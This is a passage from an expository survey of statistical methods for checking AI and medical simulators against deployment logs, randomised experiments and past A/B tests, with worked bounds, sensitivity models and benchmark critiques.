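Clipping the outcomes, by contrast, can't cause a false rejection, because it only changes the quantity being tested. For each plan and group, the researchers set the limits at the 20th and 80th percentiles among the patients they had set aside. Clipping does prevent the test from detecting errors in extreme values, since a simulated patient with a lethal level of potassium counts the same as one at the 80th percentile. Moderate changes to the limits barely changed the number of rejections, but much wider limits reduced it, because the bounds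 and margins of error grow with the range.

A poor choice of groups could also hide an error but not create one, because Cornish and colleagues chose the groups using patients who were not included in the tests. They call their procedure for choosing groups ad hoc, and a better one might find more faults.

### Later work on Pulse

Nanini and colleagues ran Pulse 1,280 times with different heart rates, blood pressures and ventilator settings, without comparing the results with real patients. In 20 runs, all with the male body, Pulse failed to produce usable output. In another 126, it gave physiologically implausible values, such as too much oxygen in the blood. Nanini and colleagues regard the two studies as complementary, because 80 of the 85 earlier rejections concern quantities that they didn't examine. Their approach finds places where a simulator breaks down by its own standards, and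 it needs no log. But a simulator can run smoothly and give plausible chloride values that are wrong for patients with sepsis, and detecting that error requires records of real patients.

Kitware, the company that maintains Pulse, appears to accept the results. Its *Building Medical Digital Twins with Pulse* describes them as valuable feedback for making the model more accurate. Version 4.4.0 includes revised physiology models, so the 85 rejections may no longer all apply. Cornish and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with access to the hospital records could test the same hypotheses on the new version to see which faults remain.

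## The case for checking simulators against randomised experiments

The study of Pulse showed that 85 forecasts were wrong, but it could not show that any of the others was right. Similarly, the support company's 10,000 chats refute neither the forecast of 80% nor the forecast of 60%. Someone who favours experiments would tell the company to hand over some chats at random instead of analysing the log further. On this view, any claim about the effect of an action needs at least some data in which the action was assigned at random. Logs and simulators can then make a small experiment more informative.

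The experiment could be very small here. The share solved under the new policy is 0.56 + 0.3q, where only q, the share of the chats the assistant now keeps that staff would solve, is unknown. The forecast of 80% is right only if q is 80%, while the forecast of 60% is right only if q is about 13%. The company could randomly pick 100 of the chats that would otherwise stay with the assistant and hand them to staff, leaving everything else unchanged. Staff should solve about 80 of them if the first forecast is right and about 13 if the second is.

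If staff solve 80 of these 100 chats, the standard error of q is four percentage points. Since q has a weight of 0.3 in the final figure, the standard error of that figure is 1.2 points. Without the log, the company would have to hand over about 1,100 chats, drawn at random from all of them, to get an equally precise estimate.

An operator whose software already makes and records random choices is always running a randomised experiment. The designs below are for operators whose main log is confounded and who can randomise only a little.

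### When users choose the model

For products that let users pick the model, Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log of users' choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replay. Each record in the log or experiment contains a context, a model, its output and a score between 0 and 1.

Let r(x, m) be the average score that output m receives in context x in the experiment. The theorem is:

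value of model a in context x = average of r(x, M) over the outputs M that replay produces for model a

Averaging this over contexts gives the model's overall value. An invented example shows why r has to come from the experiment. Half of all readers like short summaries and half like long ones. In the log, 90% of the people who read each kind of summary like that kind, because they chose a model known for it.

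| Average score | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| From readers who like short summaries | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| From readers who like long summaries | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| In the experiment | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| In the log | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Suppose replay shows that one model writes short summaries 70% of the time and another 20%. Under the experiment's scores, the first model's value is 0.615 and the second's is 0.64. Under the log's scores, the values are 0.82 and 0.78, so a company that relied on the log would pick the worse model.

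The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. Chance assigns the models in the experiment, regardless of anything about the user.
2. Replay produces outputs with the same frequencies as the deployed model would, and produces none that could not have occurred in the experiment.
3. The log, the experiment and later use all measure the same score, and a given user in a given context would score an output the same way in all three.
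4. Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden state does not affect the output.
5. The experiment draws its contexts from the population that the company cares about.

The third would fail if people rated a model more leniently when they had picked it themselves. The causal graph behind the theorem also assumes that the model affects the score only through its output. That assumption would fail if users saw the model's name or noticed that it was slow.

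The proof begins with the first and fourth assumptions. Together they imply that, within each context, the people who saw a given output in the experiment are an ordinary mix of users, so r averages over the ordinary mix of hidden states. By the third assumption, the same average applies when the company gives everyone the same model. By the second, replay gives the frequency of each output, and weighting r by these frequencies gives the model's value in that context. The fifth lets the company average these values over contexts.

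This argument does not use the log. A million more logged ratings would make the 0.84 estimate more precise, but the correct figure is 0.60.

If a model was included in the experiment, the company could also simply average that model's scores, which are already unbiased. Working through the outputs lets the company use every score for every model, since a rating of one model's short summary is also evidence about another's. This could also work for a model left out of the experiment if its outputs resembled those that people had scored, though Jin and Syrgkanis state the theorem only for models that were included.

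The fourth assumption limits the theorem to single exchanges, so the support company can't replay whole chats and score their outputs one by one. It can still randomly assign whole chats to different policies and compare how they end.

### What the log adds

Two summaries are rarely identical, so an analyst has to estimate r from features of the text, and a few dozen random assignments don't provide much data for that. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods. Two fit scores from only one source, either the experiment or the log. A pooled method fits both and sets the log's weight by testing predictions on held-out parts of the experiment. The other three either start from the log's predictions and correct them, or use the log only to learn which features to use.

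Each method then picks a model for every context, and the researchers measure how far its picks fall short of the best possible score. They first did this with artificial scores, whose true values they knew, in 24 combinations of confounding strength, log size and experiment size. The pooled method did best in 12, the experiment alone in 5 and the log alone in 4, mostly by tiny margins. Under the strongest confounding, the log-only method beat an experiment with 100 assignments when the log had 2,000 records, but lost to the same experiment when the log had 20,000, because the larger log made its picks slightly worse.

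The next test used real summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. A language model rated the summaries, and the researchers weighted its ratings to represent four types of reader. With 2,000 logged records and 20 random assignments, the pooled method fell short by 0.0128 and the experiment alone by 0.0170. With 200 assignments, the two methods were about level, at 0.0128 for the pooled method and 0.0121 for the experiment alone. These gaps may be partly noise, because the experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its shortfall with 20 assignments was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in the runs with a large one.

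Using the log alone worked almost as well as the pooled method for picking systems, so confounding did little harm to those choices. Confounding did more harm to estimates of each system's average score. With 20,000 records, estimates from the log alone had a typical error of 0.048. A method that learned features from the log and was then fitted to 200 random assignments had an error of 0.019, but it was the worst of the six methods at picking a system for each article. A company should therefore choose its method according to whether it wants to pick systems or estimate their average scores.

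The coding test used patches that AI agents had written for real software issues, and the researchers varied how much the score depended on whether a patch fixed the problem. With 2,000 logged records and 100 assignments, the feature-learning method did best when the score reflected only qualities such as a patch's size and focus. It fell behind when successful fixes were given more than about a quarter of their full weight, and at full weight its shortfall was 0.04 larger than that of the best log-based method. The features it had learned described how patches looked, which poorly predicted whether they worked.

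In both tasks, Jin and Syrgkanis created the log and the experiment by resampling one stored pool of outputs and scores. The results can be used to compare estimation methods, but not to tell whether the five assumptions would hold in a live product. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised trial before any deployment decision.

### Language models in place of people

In that design, real people still score the outputs in the experiment. A more ambitious proposal is to run the whole A/B test on language models that predict what people would do. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when such a test would give the right answer for people.

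Let W be the treatment, such as a new greeting or the old one. Let X be what the company knows about the user, Y the user's actual outcome and Y* the outcome the language model predicts. If Y* always had the same distribution as Y, the model could replace real users. Persson and colleagues consider this unrealistic and make a weaker assumption. They treat Y* as a surrogate, a term from medicine for a quick measurement, such as a blood test, that stands in for a slower outcome.

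Their first condition is surrogacy: for people with the same X and Y*, the treatment makes no further difference to Y. The prediction must therefore capture every way in which the treatment affects people. The second is comparability: the relation between Y* and Y is the same in the new test as in the past experiments from which the analyst learned it, and the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. Under both conditions, the analyst can use the past experiments to fit a calibration function μ, which gives the average human outcome for each prediction and kind of user. Then:

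effect on people = average of μ(X, Y*) under the new treatment − average of μ(X, Y*) under the old one

Suppose that in past tests of greetings, 50% of chats ended well when the model predicted 60%, and 54% did when it predicted 70%. If a new greeting raises the prediction from 60% to 70%, the calibrated effect is 4 points rather than 10. The company would be unwise to use the same calibration for handovers to a person. If the model ignores the wait for that person, two chats with the same prediction could end differently because only one was handed over, which would violate the surrogacy assumption.

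Language models also give varying answers to the same prompt. In the linear case, this noise shrinks the estimated effect by a factor of

R = s²/(s² + n²/K)

where s² is the variance of the model's average prediction among similar users, n² is the variance between repeated answers, and K is the number of answers averaged. If the two variances are equal, a single answer recovers half of the effect and an average of ten recovers 91%.

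Persson and colleagues expect that training the model on a company's own logs would make it resemble users more closely but would not teach it how they react to a change, because ordinary logs contain no marked treatments. Surrogacy is more likely to hold if the model is trained on past experiments with the treatments marked.

Past experiments can also refute surrogacy. The analyst fits μ on some of the human data, applies it to the rest and checks whether the average error under each treatment is close to zero. If it isn't, either surrogacy is false or the analyst has fitted μ badly. Passing this check does not establish surrogacy, which could still fail for the next treatment.

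For limited overlap between the old cases and the new ones, they derive a bound:

error from limited overlap ≤ 2B × (D₀ + D₁)

B is the largest possible size of an outcome. D₀ and D₁ measure how much the mix of users and predictions has changed under each treatment, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

### A trial on Upworthy's headlines

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran thousands of tests in which randomly chosen visitors saw different headlines for the same article. Persson and colleagues used the 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's click rate ten times, and calibrated its predictions on 3,603 tests.

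| | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibration with boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibration with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The estimates from the two flexible methods still fall about a third short. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but 417 tests are too few to tell whether the shortfall is due to chance. The boosted-tree estimate was closer to the truth with five answers per headline (−0.10) than with ten, which also suggests that the estimates are quite noisy.

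Linear calibration failed the surrogacy test, with an average error 3.8 standard errors from zero, while the flexible methods passed. However, the test pooled both kinds of headline, so overestimates for questions would cancel out underestimates for other headlines. Such opposing errors distort the estimated effect.

The overlap bound was too loose to be useful. When the researchers calibrated on early tests and predicted later ones, only about 18% of the distributions overlapped, and the bound came to 3.30, which is more than the largest possible error for an effect on a click rate. The actual error was at most 0.00013.

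The larger difficulty is that both conditions can be checked only for treatments that people have already received. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls Upworthy a near-ideal case because the outcome is simple, the treatments are similar and the subject is well covered in language models' training data. Few past experiments resemble a new pricing scheme or a new kind of interface, so the method has the least support for the changes a company would most like to forecast cheaply.

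No past experiment can record how people respond to something nobody has tried. This logical argument is stronger than the evidence from a simulation by Persson and colleagues, which supports it only weakly. The calibrated estimate missed a true effect of 0.72 by 0.14 for a novel treatment, but also missed a true effect of 0.30 by 0.12 for familiar treatments.

### Simulators scored on past A/B tests

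Companies have large archives of finished A/B tests, and several teams have used them to score simulators. These simulators usually prompt a language model with a persona, a written profile of a user, to predict how that person would respond to each version.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used 67 marketing tests from Amazon's archive, with 1,000 simulated customers per test, each based on a real participant. *SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) showed invented personas screenshots of two web designs and compared the winners with the results of 47 past tests. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) built 935 personas from shopping records and used 40 tests, half about clicks and half about subscriptions.

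| | Tests | Direction right | Simple baseline | Accuracy on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut and Masoero | 67 | 70% | 57% (always predict a gain) | Typical error several times the median effect |
| Rieder and colleagues | 47 | 67% | 62% (always pick the new design) | Not scored |
| Benomar and colleagues, clicks | 20 | 75% | 45% (same model, no persona) | Not scored |
| Benomar and colleagues, subscriptions | 20 | 80% | 65% (same model, no persona) | Not scored |

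Many of the 67 effects in the Amazon archive were so small that a rerun of the same test would have had the same sign only 69% of the time. The simulator's 70% is therefore about as high as any forecast no better than a rerun could score on this archive, but it isn't far above the 57% from always predicting a gain. The simulator also leaned towards predicting gains, which raises its score without any knowledge of the particular test.

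In the version of their paper published at the COLM conference, Hut and Masoero conclude that the simulator captures a signal about direction. In the other version, which adds the stricter baselines, they no longer regard the agreement as clear evidence of such a signal, and this second interpretation fits the numbers better.

The simulated customers reacted more strongly than real ones did. Hut and Masoero corrected this by simulating the period before each test, when every customer saw the old version, and learning to predict real clicks from simulated ones. For 16 tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. They don't compare the corrected predictions with a forecast of no effect, which would also have a small error when the true effects are small.

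Rieder and colleagues' simulator was right 67% of the time, but always choosing the new design would have scored 62%, because that design had won in 28 of the 45 tests in which the simulation reached a verdict. This is a stricter baseline than the coin flip they use. When the old design had won, the simulator identified it in only 8 of 17 cases. Accuracy was higher, at 75%, when the simulated users agreed quickly enough that a verdict needed no more than 70 of them, which might help a designer decide which verdicts to trust.

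Benomar and colleagues report larger gains over the baselines, but they had only 20 tests per outcome, which gives a standard error of about ten points. They also chose the form of the question after trying four forms on the same tests. For clicks, the other three scored between 40% and 45%. With the form they chose, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 78% of all 40 tests right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 60%, so a company couldn't assume that the method would work as well with a different model.

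A simulator can also reproduce the direction of a famous experiment's effect but get its size badly wrong. *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025) describes a Stanford simulation of a study in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. Among 20,000 simulated users, the message raised turnout by 3.9%, compared with about 0.4% in reality. The simulation also understated how far the effect spread through friends. Upworthy's simulated readers, in contrast, reacted too weakly, so no single correction factor would correct every simulator.

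### Which tests, and had the model seen them?

The choice of tests affects all these scores. Rieder and colleagues included only tests that had reached statistical significance, and they cite an industry estimate that just 20–30% do. Benomar and colleagues started with more than 90 tests and dropped those with unclear results. Both choices make the benchmark less noisy, but they remove many of the small effects that are hardest to predict, so the scores would probably be lower on a company's next batch of ideas. Hut and Masoero kept inconclusive tests, and their benchmark was too noisy to show whether the simulator had any predictive ability.

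A model's training data may also include the experiments' results. Some of the tests used by Rieder and colleagues come from Wikimedia fundraising in 2010 and 2011, whose results are public, and the Facebook study is well known. The company tests are less likely to have this problem because their results were private, but the winning design may have gone live and entered the training data, while the losing one was dropped.

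Persson and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised the headlines by giving it the first four words of 300 of them. Its completions had little in common with the real ones. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but the test wouldn't detect whether the model had been trained on articles about which kinds of Upworthy headline did well.

Recording forecasts before a test begins would remove both doubts, as OpenAI's registered forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates did. All three teams instead scored their simulators on finished tests. Hut and Masoero also knew which customers had entered each test, an advantage a real forecaster would lack.

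### What experiments cost and what they miss

A randomised experiment avoids most of these doubts, but it can require many users. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in a success rate near p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people. If p is 70%, detecting a difference of ten points takes about 340 people per group, and detecting a difference of two points takes 8,400. Detecting that a harm has doubled from one user in 10,000 to two takes about 240,000 per group. In interviews by Rieder and colleagues, practitioners said that some pages had too little traffic to test and that low traffic led some teams to try only one or two cautious designs.

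Slow outcomes are even harder to test. An experiment on emotional dependence might have to run for months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Analysts often use an early sign, such as time spent in the first week, as a surrogate for the later outcome. Persson and colleagues point out that using a language model to predict the early sign adds a second surrogate, and both have to be valid.

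Experiments also expose people to the treatment being tested. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of a human pilot, n, to minimise

n × c + N × L × (probability that the estimated effect is seriously wrong)

where c is the cost of including one person in the pilot, N is the number of people who will eventually get the change, and L is the loss per person from a wrong decision. The pilot should be larger when mistakes are expensive and when the treatment is unlike anything tested before. This works for banners and greetings. It is of less use when a developer suspects that a model harms vulnerable users, because few people would accept assigning such users to it at random, however small the group. A simulator is most tempting in that situation, and there will be no experiment to check it against.

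A cautious compromise is to use simulators to screen out weak ideas and test the rest on people. Hut and Masoero warn that this could discard changes that help customers the simulator represents badly, such as infrequent users, before anyone measures the benefit.

A small trial can also give different results from a full launch. Handing over 100 extra chats would hardly lengthen the support company's queue, but handing over all of them would. The company could estimate the effect of a full launch more accurately by switching the whole service between policies on randomly chosen days, but this would expose every user to the policy being tested.

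Finally, the results go out of date. Spotify warns that a calibration learned today may be invalid in six months, because providers update their models and users change. The same is true of the support company's 100 chats, since a new version of the assistant may keep different chats, and the old value of q would then no longer apply. If nobody has tried an action since the update, the logs can't show whether its effect has changed. The cheapest remedy is to keep the experiment running by handing over a small random share of the kept chats after every release.

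## How much can logs from a deployed AI system refute?

The more a log contains about the planned change, the stronger the case that it can refute the simulator's predictions, and the weaker the case for running an experiment. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on how many logged users already received the treatment whose effects the simulator predicts, which a developer can count.

For an outcome between 0 and 1, the width of the no-assumption bounds is one minus the propensity of the planned actions, so the bounds are usually much wider for a long plan than for a single handover. The table assumes that a system takes the planned action 70% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, and that 80% of the chats that follow the whole plan end well.

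| Steps in the plan | Chats that follow all of it | Bounds on the share that would end well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56% to 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 13% to 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% to 99% |

Only an almost absurd ten-step forecast would fall outside these bounds. Real systems often have better coverage, because their choices tend to be correlated across steps. If the assistant takes the first planned step in 70% of chats, and at each later step keeps to the plan 95% of the time, 44% of chats follow all ten steps. Cornish and colleagues also expect some long plans to be fairly common among people who have reached a particular stage, even if they are rare overall. A developer should therefore count the chats that followed the whole plan instead of multiplying the overall rates for each step.

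A model that nobody has deployed has a propensity of zero, so the bounds on how its users would fare run from 0 to 1, and logs can't refute any forecast of that outcome. Logs can refute more when a change affects only some chats. Suppose the company plans to change only how it treats refund disputes, which make up 5% of chats. The log then determines the overall share of solved chats to within five points, so it can refute a forecast of the total that falls outside that range. It has no data on how the new treatment would work on the disputes, which is probably what the company wants to know.

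### When no two responses are alike

Coverage seems hopeless for written text. Even if a model gave each token of a 100-token response a probability of 95%, it would produce that exact response only 0.6% of the time. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports the overlap between language models' answers to the same health question on different runs, calculated as the number of items two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged between 0.59 and 0.66 for clinical concepts, depending on how the researchers accessed the models, but only about 0.17 for cited web pages.

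Developers therefore have to treat many texts as one action, such as "approves the refund" or "gives instructions". Grouping restores coverage, but only if each group represents the same action in the log, in the simulator and in the planned change. Epidemiologists have long had this problem with treatments that come in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use a bottle. A programme that got every mother to start might produce a different mix of these feeding patterns, and so different infant weights, than among mothers who chose to start.

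*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* allows the versions in a group to differ as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to the effect. The no-assumption bounds depend on this because they apply logged results to the new policy. If a customer's problem was solved after some response in the group, it counts as solved under the new policy, so the customer must fare equally well with whichever response in the group the new system would give.

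Responses to refund requests can be grouped fairly safely by whether the assistant triggered a payment. An approved customer receives the same amount on the same day in the log, in the simulator and under a plan to approve every request, and the wording of the response is unlikely to determine whether the customer writes again. Suppose 10,000 customers ask for a refund. The assistant approves 6,000 requests, in thousands of different wordings, and 5,400 of those customers don't contact the company again within a week. The log doesn't show what the other 4,000 customers would have done if approved, so under the plan, between 54% and 94% of all customers would not contact the company again within a week. A simulator that forecasts 97% is wrong.

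Defining the action as "gives instructions" is riskier. Suppose the current model gives instructions in 8,000 of 10,000 technical chats and 6,400 of those customers solve their problem, which puts the bounds at 64% to 84%. A new model would give instructions every time, and the simulator forecasts that 55% of customers would succeed. The current model writes four or five steps, but the new one writes thirty, and many customers would give up halfway. The log contains no thirty-step instructions, so the new model's action has a propensity of zero, and the forecast could be right even though it falls outside the bounds. The developer could have noticed the difference by running the new model on the logged chats and reading its replies.

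Splitting the group would avoid the mistake but reduce coverage. If 2,000 of the 8,000 sets of instructions had been long, the log could provide bounds for long instructions, but they would be 80 points wide.

A developer will usually need a classifier to sort the responses. If it misses an approved refund, the analysis treats the result as unknown, which only widens the bounds. But if it marks a response as an approval when the customer got no money, the bounds may be wrong. With 300 such errors among the 6,000, the floor of 54% could be three points too high, or the ceiling of 94% three points too low. A strict classifier that leaves out doubtful cases is therefore better for refutation.

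### Users who return, affect one another or leave

If 10,000 chats come from 1,000 customers with ten chats each, the developer can average each customer's results and treat the customers, rather than the chats, as independent. The margin of error at the usual 5% level is then 0.043 instead of 0.014.

Effects that build up over time are harder to test with logs. If trust in the assistant, or dependence on it, grows from chat to chat, the relevant action is everything the assistant did in all ten chats. A customer whom the assistant hands over 70% of the time has only a 3% chance of being handed over in all ten, if the decisions are independent. For outcomes that take months to develop, the log may contain almost nobody who received the planned treatment throughout, even if each action is common.

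The same arithmetic applies when users affect one another. For example, if five programmers share a code base, a patch that one accepts from an AI assistant can break another's work. The developer can treat the team as the unit of analysis, but if each programmer independently uses the assistant 70% of the time, all five use it in only 17% of cases.

Some users leave before anyone records an outcome. Suppose 700 of the 7,000 customers handed to staff do so, and staff solve 5,040 of the remaining 6,300 problems. The outcomes of those 700 chats are unknown, as are those of the 3,000 the assistant kept. The bounds on the share of problems staff would solve if they handled every chat therefore widen to 50.4% and 87.4%. An analyst who dropped the 700 would calculate a lower bound of 54.2% and wrongly reject a forecast of 52%. The developer could avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that the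 log always contains, such as whether the customer left within two minutes.

### Actions that drop out of the log

Coverage can shrink after a developer follows a simulator's advice. If the company hands over every chat, its new logs contain no chats that the assistant kept, so nobody would notice if a later version of the assistant became able to resolve the chats it hands over. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, analyse this problem for an operator whose simulator was exactly right about the past, but an unrecorded variable, such as demand for a product, then drifts. The operator's software chooses actions from recorded information alone, so confounding isn't a problem, but some actions never appear in the data.

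A shop that always orders 20 units and sells them all learns nothing about whether it could have sold 30. Recalibrating its simulator on the latest sales doesn't help if the estimate for each order size depends only on data about that size, because the simulator then keeps its old estimate for 30. In one example by Parikh and colleagues, the untried action improves by D in every period in which the operator takes the usual one, and it catches up at time T₀. Over T periods, the operator loses at least this much compared with the best fixed plan:

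D × ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

With D at 1 and T₀ at 10, the loss is about 2,500 after 109 periods and 10,000 after 209. Recalibrating more often makes no difference.

Nobody can detect such a change from the record alone. If two worlds differ only in the effects of untried actions, their records are identical until someone tries one. Parikh and colleagues use this to put a minimum price on detection. Let c be the least that a single try costs when nothing has changed. A test with false-alarm rate α that misses a real change with probability β will, in an unchanged world, cost on average at least

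c × (1 − α − β)

With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the minimum expected loss from testing is 0.75c. The actual loss will usually be higher, because noisy outcomes require many tries. The result also means that an operator who caps this loss limits the chance of finding a change.

Whether an experiment is worth running depends on what the operator can learn from ordinary data. If the operator knows how each type of customer responds to every order size, it may be able to work out the new mix of types from current sales, and from that the effect of orders that nobody has placed. Passive recalibration then eventually finds the best action without an experiment. Parikh and colleagues identify two situations in which an experiment can do better. In the first, ordinary data are not enough to determine what changed, so recalibration settles on a worse action. In the second, the change is still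 under way, and recalibration lags behind it.

The comparison used a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, with six possible order sizes. An experiment tried other orders at random on some machines for a fixed period, while exploring strategies could try them on any machine at any time. The percentages are relative to never updating the simulator, except for the cost of experiments in the last row, which is relative to passive recalibration.

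| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong orders are cheap | No strategy gained more than about 3% |
| Wrong orders are expensive, demand shifts at few machines | Recalibration gained 12–18% at most speeds of change, and exploration lost money |
| Wrong orders are expensive, demand shifts at many machines | Median gain of 72% for experiments, 51% for recalibration, 35% and 50% for two exploring strategies |
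| Wrong orders are expensive, nothing changes | Experiments cost about 2% in most cases, and the exploring strategies lost 16–30% and 87–96% |

The gains in the middle rows are for shifts in the two most affected zones, where ordinary sales didn't reveal the shift. Experiments did best in 16 of the 25 versions of the third situation, and an exploring strategy did best in 8. In a smaller fleet where the shift reversed every 256 days, the advantage of experiments over recalibration fell to 2%. The simulator helped decide whether to test and estimate what a test would cost, but using it to choose among possible tests worked no better than choosing at random. These results come from one simulated vending machine business, so the boundaries between the situations may be different for an AI product, but the theorems on detection don't depend on that business.

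### Limiting the strength of hidden causes

Where the log does contain the planned action, a developer can narrow the bounds by assuming that hidden causes exist but have limited strength. The statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed a popular way to do this in 2006, called the marginal sensitivity model. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, define it as follows. Let e(x) be the propensity of an action among users with recorded facts x, and let e(x, u) be the propensity when the hidden causes u are known as well. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). For a confounding limit Λ of at least 1, the model assumes that

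1/Λ ≤ (odds of e(x, u)) / (odds of e(x)) ≤ Λ

When Λ is 1, hidden causes have no influence on the action. When Λ has no limit, the model gives the no-assumption bounds. The support assistant hands over 70% of chats, so the odds of handover are 7 to 3, or 2.33. If Λ is 2, the account notes can at most halve or double those odds for a particular chat, to 1.17 or 4.67, so the probability of handover is between 54% and 82%.

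The limit on the action also limits the missing outcomes. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) derives this from Bayes' rule. Staff failed to solve 20% of the chats they received. If Λ is 2, the share of kept chats they would have failed to solve is between half and twice that, or 10% to 40%. The same rule applies to successes, but the limits it gives are looser here. Staff would therefore have solved between 60% and 90% of the kept chats, and putting these values of q into 0.56 + 0.3q gives 74% and 83%.

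| Λ | Kept chats that staff would have solved | Solved if the assistant hands over every chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% to 90% | 74% to 83% |
| 3 | 40% to 93% | 68% to 84% |
| 6 | 13% to 97% | 60% to 85% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 56% to 86% |

A forecast of 85% is right only if staff would have failed with 3.3% of the kept chats, a sixth of their usual failure rate, so it is consistent with the logs only if Λ is at least 6. The forecast of 60% also requires a Λ of at least 6, because success would have to be a sixth as common among the kept chats. The worst case of 56% would require hidden causes so strong that no finite Λ allows it.

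A limit can also show whether handing over helps, which the no-assumption bounds can never do. With Λ at 2, the assistant would have solved between 25% and 75% of the chats it handed over, so keeping every chat would solve between 32.5% and 67.5% of all chats. That range is below the 74% to 83% for handing over every chat. The two ranges don't touch until Λ reaches 2.5, so handing over every chat is better than keeping every chat for any smaller limit.

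A limit of 2 is a weaker restriction in Tan's model than in Rosenbaum's older one. In Tan's model, a Λ of 2 lets each user's odds differ from the average by a factor of 2, so the odds of two users with the same recorded facts can differ by a factor of 4. Rosenbaum's model directly limits how much the odds of two such users can differ. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) works out how the two models are related.

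The range can also depend on the method used to calculate it. In an example by Dorn and Guo with Λ at 2, the narrowest correct range for an average outcome is from −0.27 to 0.27. When the recorded facts vary enough (a standard deviation of 3), an earlier method gives a range more than three times as wide because it doesn't use all the information in those facts. If Dorn and Guo's method uses a poor model of the outcome, its range becomes too wide rather than too narrow, which is the safer error for refutation.

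If staff always block handovers for a few customers, those customers' odds of a handover are zero, which no finite limit on how much hidden causes can change the odds will allow. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) relaxes the model by adding a second number, δ, the share of users for whom hidden causes may exceed the limit.

The same kind of limit can apply to customers who left. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) states it for missing data, as a limit on how strongly the odds of recording an outcome may depend on the outcome itself.

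### Choosing a limit

According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose Λ from their prior beliefs about hidden causes. A developer can postpone this choice by reporting the Λ at which the verdict changes, which is 6 for the forecast of 85%. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from Booking.com, calls this kind of figure a robustness value, though its version measures the strength of hidden causes on a different scale. Readers still have to judge whether hidden causes that strong are plausible.

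One way to judge how large Λ should be is to measure how strongly a known cause affects the action. Suppose the company recorded the warning flag from the account notes for one month, and the proportions matched the earlier example. The assistant handed over 1,000 of 3,000 flagged chats, for odds of 0.5, and 6,000 of 7,000 unflagged ones, for odds of 6. Across all chats, the odds are 2.33. The flag therefore changes the odds by a factor of up to 4.7, so a log that omits it has a hidden cause at least that strong. With Λ at 4.7, the bounds are about 61% and 85%.

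This way of setting the limit is cautious because it considers only how the flag affects the action. Staff solved half of the flagged chats they received, so the flag predicts the outcome poorly. The true rate in that example, 74.5%, is within the bounds even when Λ is 2.

*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) made this comparison for each of the 47 recorded facts about patients in a hospital dataset. For all but eight or nine of them, depending on the method, a hidden cause with the same influence could have overturned the result.

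According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), such comparisons require the analyst to assume that omitting the hidden cause produces the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded one. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that benchmarks of this kind can't rule out confounding. An unrecorded cause may be as strong as the recorded ones, even though developers usually record what they already know to be important. In the support company, staff read the notes because the transcript didn't contain what they needed.

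An experiment can show that a limit is too low. Suppose the company runs its experiment on 100 of the kept chats and staff solve 40 of them. The failure rate is 60%, three times the usual 20%, so Λ must be at least 3, apart from sampling error. But an experiment alone can't show that a limit is high enough. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that experimental data can't provide a useful upper limit on confounding without further assumptions. An experiment of any size could miss a very narrow group of users among whom hidden causes are much stronger.

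Fawkes and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the error from confounding changes smoothly between similar users. The company doesn't need an upper limit to forecast the overall average, because the experiment estimates q directly. It would need one, or a similar assumption, to forecast from its old logs for particular kinds of customer.

### Limits over several decisions

Small distortions at each step compound over a plan. If the planned action has a propensity of 0.7 and Λ is 1.5, hidden causes can put a user's true probability of receiving it anywhere between 61% and 78%. Over five such steps, the probability that the user receives the whole plan could be between 8% and 28%, compared with 17% without hidden causes. Over ten steps, it could be between 0.7% and 8%.

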